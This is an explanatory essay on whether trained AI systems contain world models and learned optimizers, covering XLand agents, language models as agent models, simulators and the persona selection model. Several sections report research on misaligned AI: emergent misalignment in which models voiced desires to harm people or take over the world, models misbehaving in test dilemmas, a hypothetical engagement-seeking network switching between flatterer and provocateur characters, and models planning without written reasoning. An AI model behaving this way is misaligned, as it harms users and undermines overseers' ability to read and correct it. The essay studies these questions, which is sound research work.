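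Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For random choices, δ has to be below one half, because an agent in the door example that picks its button by flipping a coin succeeds half the time, and so does at least half as well as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough, though their number still grows exponentially with depth.

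### A world model is not an optimizer

The theorem proves that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the agent plans with that information. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal, state and stage of progress would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract the probabilities from the table, but using it would involve no search. Inferring a learned optimizer from a world model requires a further argument, such as the claim that planning is more compact than the table.

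Their experiment doesn't fill this gap either, because they built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the experiment tests whether an observer can recover a world model, not whether training produces one in a network that wasn't built to learn one.

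Training on many goals isn't the only way to get a world model. The result about one-step agents doesn't rule out world models in language models, even though next-token prediction is a one-step task. A one-step agent's choice shows only which action it prefers, whereas a language model outputs probabilities, and the log loss is lowest when those probabilities are correct. Rofin and colleagues found that networks trained to predict Othello moves also represent squares that don't affect the next move.

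A model trained to predict recorded text can still learn something different from what an agent needs to know. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, hospital records will often show deaths after its use, even if it helps. To predict the records, a model only needs to learn that deaths often follow the drug, but an agent choosing a treatment needs to know whether the drug helps.

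### Goals built from simple conditions

In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on a huge number of goals in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generated the landscapes, games and goals (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). In its announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind contrasted these agents with AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each.

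Each goal consists of conditions that are true or false at a given moment, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the opponent is near the yellow pyramid". A goal has one or more options, and the agent meets it when every condition in any one option holds at once. For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or be near the yellow sphere while it can see an opponent who isn't holding that sphere. With about 200 conditions and up to three options of three conditions each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

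The agent received its goal as an input, along with a first-person view and an indication of whether it was holding something. At each of an episode's 900 steps, the simulator gave a reward of 1 if the state of the world satisfied the goal and 0 otherwise. This is a single reward function that takes the goal as an input and scores the results of the players' actions. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's is to stay out of sight, so the same state can give one player a reward of 1 and the other 0.

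Rewards from different goals were hard to combine. Some tasks allow far more reward than others, so a simple average would mostly measure performance on the high-reward tasks. Stooke and colleagues divided each task's score by an estimate of the best achievable score for that task. They counted one agent as better than another only if it did at least as well at every percentile from the worst task to the median, and strictly better at one or more. Pretraining avoids this problem because the log loss puts every task on the same scale.

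The agent needed well-chosen tasks as well as varied ones, because most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard for it to learn from. The researchers kept only tasks on which the agent usually beat a player acting at random but rarely scored very highly, and updated the selection as the agent improved. In one experiment, removing this selection cut performance on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65 percent.

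### What transferred to unseen goals

The final agent earned some reward on 95 percent of the held-out test tasks. The researchers judged the rest impossible, in most cases because the agent had to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor. Earning some reward is a low standard, since it takes only one successful step out of 900, but the agent's median score was also 112 percent of the reference score set by the best mix of previously trained agents. It could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on.

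The agent also learned new tasks faster than an untrained network. On a set of hand-made tasks, it started at 39 percent of the theoretical maximum reward and reached 77 percent after 100 million steps of practice on each task, which took about 30 minutes. Networks trained from scratch with the same amount of practice reached 9 percent.

Stooke and colleagues also changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as when they reset its memory at the change. It was retargetable, at least in the sense that its behavior followed the goal it was given. Varied goals could also help an agent learn the intended criterion. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, an agent could confuse doors with red things because reaching either earned the same reward. If some episodes had rewarded reaching doors and others reaching red things, in mazes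 where the red things were not doors, an agent that confused them would have lost reward.

Training on more goals can't correct an assumption that is true in every training world but false elsewhere. None of XLand's training worlds contained a pit that an agent could not escape. On a hand-made task with a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there instead of building a ramp across.

The worlds and opponents varied along with the goals, so it is hard to tell how much the varied goals contributed. The researchers tested parts of their method by removing them, but they kept the varied goals. Separating the effect of many objectives from that of many situations would require a similar agent trained on one goal in the same worlds.

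The agent's behavior is also weak evidence of a learned search. In a puzzle about arranging three cubes, it shuffled them for dozens of seconds until an arrangement satisfied the goal, then stopped. It never saw its reward, so it apparently recognized success from what it could see. But trying out arrangements in the world is different from comparing plans internally, and Stooke and colleagues described this experimentation as a general rule of thumb for when the agent doesn't know what to do.

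In another test, the agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it glimpsed a yellow sphere. Its estimate of the reward for putting the pyramid next to the sphere jumped, and it switched to that option. The agent was comparing options by expected reward, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by optimization. However, the researchers had designed the network to estimate the value of each option separately and favor the highest, so training supplied the estimates but not the comparison.

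## Predicting authors who have goals of their own

DeepMind needed a program to generate XLand's goals, but web text comes from people who already had goals. They write to sell a car, win an argument or get a refund, and what they want affects the words they choose. A model that can infer what a writer wants should predict the next word better, so training with a single log loss could lead a model to represent a great many objectives. It would represent them as facts about authors, and its own predictions would still be scored the same way.

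Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in a short passage on modeling humans. People often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization. It could then reuse the same machinery to optimize, becoming a learned optimizer itself. Predicting a person might even require running something like human judgment inside the model, "complete with internal motives". Hubinger and colleagues thought this could matter even for tasks that aren't about people, as long as people produced the training data.

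There is fairly good evidence that language models represent some of what authors believe and intend, but it is much less clear whether the mechanisms that do this ever acquire an objective of their own.

### Traces of authors inside a model

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the context, and that these inferences shape what the model writes. In one example, a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber while Pat watches. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 had Pat predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and then explained why this was wrong. OpenAI had trained this version further to follow instructions,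 so the example doesn't show what pretraining alone can do.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed. He trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first type of author, it generated articles consistent with that type 89 percent of the time.

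The encyclopedia contradicted itself, so it would make little sense to ask what the network as a whole believed. But most individual articles were consistent, and the network had to track each article's author to predict its text. Web text is similar. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else such an unusual author would believe.

The encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but don't want anything. A 2017 experiment by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, which Andreas also discusses, involves something closer to intentions. They trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single number in its internal state tracked whether a review was favorable, and predicted whether movie reviews were favorable or unfavorable with 92 percent accuracy. When the researchers fixed that number at its maximum or minimum, the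 network wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found something similar for beliefs about the state of a scene. When models were given laboratory instructions, their internal state represented which beakers were full. After the researchers edited that state to represent a beaker as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

Andreas's evidence about goals came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent with a prompt in which a Professor Smith answered other questions after careful thought, and fewer than 20 percent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. This evidence is weaker than the experiments on reviews and beakers because the researchers changed only the prompt. A model could have learned that accurate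 answers tend to follow scholarly-sounding text without representing the professor's wish to be truthful.

Andreas wrote that these experiments reveal only limited aspects of belief and desire. He also doubted that a network with a fixed number of layers could do the branching search that planning often requires. The results support the claim that predictors represent authors and use those representations, but none shows a model searching for the best way to achieve an author's goal.

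### Two authors and three options

A small example shows what an ideal predictor does with authors' objectives. Suppose that two authors each write down one of three options, always the one they value most:

| Option | Value to author 1 | Value to author 2 | Average value | Best prediction if the author is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

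If the context makes clear who is writing, the predictor gives A a probability of 1 for author 1 and C a probability of 1 for author 2. If both authors are equally likely, the best prediction gives A and C a probability of 1/2 each, as with two tasks that share a context. The lowest possible average log loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

A system that gave both authors' objectives equal weight would choose B, which has the highest average value. A predictor that was certain of B would have an infinite log loss, because neither author writes it. A predictor that gave each option a probability of one third would still have a loss of 1.10 nats. The ideal predictor can use both authors' objectives to make its predictions, but it doesn't pursue either objective or their average.

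The difference remains when one author is more common. If author 1 writes four-fifths of the text, the average values become 8 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C. A system that maximizes average value would always choose A, but the predictor still gives C a probability of 20 percent. As in the chess example, it also reproduces the authors' mistakes at their usual rate.

To generate text with the predictor, a developer draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. If the first draw is A, the context now points to author 1, and the predictor's later predictions match author 1's choices. Each text then looks like the work of somebody with a steady aim, although half of the texts reflect one aim and half the other. Andreas similarly argues that language models start with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs and pick one up as the text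 grows.

With only three options, the predictor doesn't need the authors' values. It can store "author 1 writes A" and "author 2 writes C". But suppose there are ten options, and the context gives a different selection each time. There are 1,013 possible selections of two or more. For each author, the predictor could store a choice for every selection, or store ten values and pick the available option with the highest value. The second method takes much less space, so the compression argument for learned optimizers applies to authors too.

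A network that used this method would be comparing options by an explicit criterion, which is a very small search. It would have less reason to do this when predicting real people, because a lot of text reflects their habits. For example, someone who has ordered the same coffee for ten years is easier to predict from habit than from a list of their tastes.

### Containing an optimizer without being one

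A detective predicting which house a burglar will rob next may rank the houses by how much jewelry they contain and how easy they are to enter. The detective uses the burglar's criteria but doesn't want to rob anybody. A predictor could likewise search for text that would serve an author's goals, while its own output depended only on what the author was likely to write.

This case doesn't fit neatly into the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues, who apply "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network that runs an optimization process and warn against imagining a separate agent inside it. The predictor with ten values per author does run such a process, but no author's values consistently select the network's outputs, as a mesa-objective would. The values change with the author being predicted, and the network still has to turn the results into probabilities. It seems fair to say that the network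 contains optimizers without being one, although this stretches the original vocabulary.

Such a network's objective is also hard to infer from its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from a behavioral objective, the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. An observer who saw only texts from the case with an unknown author would see A half the time, C half the time and never B. The observer would naturally infer that the system ranks A and C equally and B lower. Neither author has that ranking, and the network isn't using it.

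The 2022 essay "Simulators", published on an alignment forum, generalized this idea. It described a model trained only to predict as a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern both a fox and a rabbit without favoring either. It argued that a predictor can likewise simulate agents with any objective, and with any level of competence up to the model's own. Plenty of text, such as the year in a timestamp, involves no agent at all.

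The essay also disputed the idea that a language model is an agent that wants only to predict text. Such an agent would have reasons to make its text easier to predict, perhaps by steering toward repetition, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. But pretraining never rewards such steering, since a model's predictions don't change the training text. This is a good argument about incentives, but it is less decisive about what a trained network is, because the essay limited its thesis to models that training has succeeded in making faithful predictors. The theory of learned optimizers raises doubts about whether training does this.

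The distinction between model and character also does little to prevent harm in practice. If a program generates the next steps of a thief's plan and carries them out, the theft happens whether or not the network has an objective of its own.

### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a model might predict a person by running something like that person's judgment. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text is a different and often harder task than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. To write "8,051, 83, 97", the author only has to multiply 83 by 97. The predictor is given 8,051 first and has to factor it. For large enough primes, nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

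People give predictors similar problems without meaning to. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but guessing which one a particular person will make up next would take extraordinary insight. An author may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict in one pass through its layers for each token. The model also has to predict people's mistakes, much as an actress might reproduce a man's errors on stage. She has to know him well to do this, and she isn't as error-prone as he is. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

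One reader accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but objected to comparing its difficulty with that of "being a human", since people could also do better at most things they attempt. Another pointed out that the argument covers only what the models are trained to do, although the title is about what they are. In the discussion, Yudkowsky defended a weaker claim that is hard to dispute, that being human isn't enough to do the task perfectly.

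If prediction differs from imitation, a network can predict what an author will write without adopting the author's motives. This makes it less likely that simulated people are the main source of optimization in a language model. But it gives more reason to examine the machinery that infers who is writing and what they will do, which would have to be more capable than many of the authors it predicts.

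That machinery might itself perform a search. A network could compare several possible authors and keep those who best explain the text so far, much as some regression networks seem to fit a line to the examples in their context. It would then be a learned optimizer, but it would optimize for fit to the text, which is close to the log loss, no matter how many goals the authors had.

### What the training loss leaves open

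People on both sides tend to infer what goes on inside a model from how developers trained it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this confuses two levels. He too uses evolution as an analogy, pointing out that a person doing a math problem is thinking about math, not reproduction. He adds that, according to one prominent neuroscience theory, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, yet nobody concludes from this that people don't really think.

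His most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. A model has to track how many characters are already on a line and compare this with the line's usual length. Claude represents these quantities as positions along spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a method nobody could have guessed from the formula for the log loss.

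Alexander was answering people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors, but his point applies just as well to the claim that these models want to predict tokens. We can't tell whether a network has an objective from the loss alone, or from the line-break research, which only concerns how a network represents a quantity.

However, pretraining would push against any objective that distorted predictions on the training text, because the distortion would raise the loss. Suppose that the predictor in the example of the two authors had come to prefer A, and gave A 60 percent and C 40 percent when the author was unknown. Its loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.714 nats. That increase is small, about 0.02 nats per affected token, and an objective that affected predictions only in situations absent from the text would not raise the training loss at all.

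Pretraining could produce mechanisms for pursuing goals, but it doesn't obviously favor applying them to the same goal in every context, and it mildly discourages this. Further training can change this because it rewards consistent behavior across many conversations.

### Training one character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that this further training mostly selects and refines a single character, the Assistant, who then answers users' questions. They are unsure how complete this account is. A model that has only been pretrained can simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. One such version of Claude continued a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm one.

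Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model then also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although its new training data had nothing to do with either. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues suggest explaining it by asking what sort of person would give insecure code to someone who asked for help. Such a person might be malicious, and a malicious person would also say hostile things in other conversations.

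Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the characters who might be answering is malicious, and that malicious characters give insecure code 90 percent of the time, while the others give it by mistake 5 percent of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability that the character is malicious from 1 percent to 15 percent, and a second raises it to 77 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both kinds of character usually complied, the answers would be no evidence of malice. Researchers have found that the broad misalignment doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

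Training adjusts weights, and it need not amount to applying Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think that the strict version of this idea is probably too strong. But other researchers have found signs of the characters inside models:

- Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found an internal feature that strongly controlled it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.
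- Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors", patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as evil or flattery. Prompts and training could both strengthen them, and strengthening them produced the matching behavior.
- Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in the pretrained models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

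These experiments suggest that a trait can come from predicting people and still spread well beyond the context in which a developer trained it. A pretrained model normally stops simulating a villain when the story ends, but after further training, some of the villain's traits can appear in conversations on any topic.

### Traits that spread and traits that don't

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the persona account, because if training on insecure code can change a whole character, training on good behavior should be able to do so too.

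Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., *Alignment Science Blog*, May 2026) reports both results. It used a test in which older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma.

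One possible explanation is that the two kinds of training reveal different amounts about a character. Many sorts of people would behave well in a situation that looks like a test, including some who would behave badly elsewhere. Careful advice about a stranger's dilemma requires reasons, which reveal more about what the adviser values. Giving insecure code to someone who asked for help may also reveal a lot about the giver's values. This explanation fits the results, but such explanations are easy to construct afterward, and nobody has yet used this one to predict reliably which traits will spread.

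The pretraining text matters too. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a pretraining dataset made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behavior made it behave better. The loss function was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the characters that the text described.

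### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

If further training only selected a character, that character's preferences should affect only what the character says. Marks and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the next word of a user's message about a coin flip. In the message, the user offers the model one task for heads and another for tails, then begins to report the result. In one version, heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply.

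Nothing in the message indicates how the coin landed, so a good predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across 50 variants, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it tended to favor the result that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 from usually stayed near 50 percent.

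This is the clearest evidence here of a preference affecting predictions outside its context, and the effect appeared only after further training. The model was predicting the user's words, yet a preference that supposedly belongs to the Assistant changed the prediction. The distortion is large. If the coin had landed tails, the log loss on that word would have been about 4.6 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even prediction.

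The result can be explained without a hidden planner. Further training also teaches models to avoid harmful text, and a model that avoids such text in general might favor heads without comparing the consequences of heads and tails. Outside conversations, these models usually behave much like pretrained ones. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking it as a user's message, the model continued the text as part of a computer file.

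### Whose objective is it?

Researchers disagree about where a finished assistant's goals are, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop doing so.

On an intermediate view, the optimizers a network contains could come to serve a new objective. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to choose whichever character holds a given user's attention, such as a flatterer for one person and a provocateur for another. None of those characters needs to want engagement, but the network as a whole would still select its outputs for engagement, even if the mechanism that chose between characters was very simple. The network would have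 learned the characters' skills from the varied authors in its pretraining text, and the later reward would add the objective.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most goals to remain those of the characters. Later training usually rewards things that a helpful person might plausibly say, so refining an existing character is an easy way to earn that reward. They also expect training to reuse a network's existing structures, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Hubinger and colleagues also had reuse in mind, but they worried that a network might use its machinery for predicting optimizers to pursue a goal of its own.

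However, reinforcement learning can work without characters to imitate. Networks trained from random weights, without any human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, so whatever goal-directed behavior they have can't come from predicting people. In its summary of the persona selection model, Anthropic raises the concern that longer and more intensive training after pretraining could make assistants less like characters. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed such a change during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training.

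The Assistant's aims may become harder to notice from a model's words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A written plan at least shows which aims the Assistant expresses, but if the model plans internally, researchers have to look for those aims in the network's activity.
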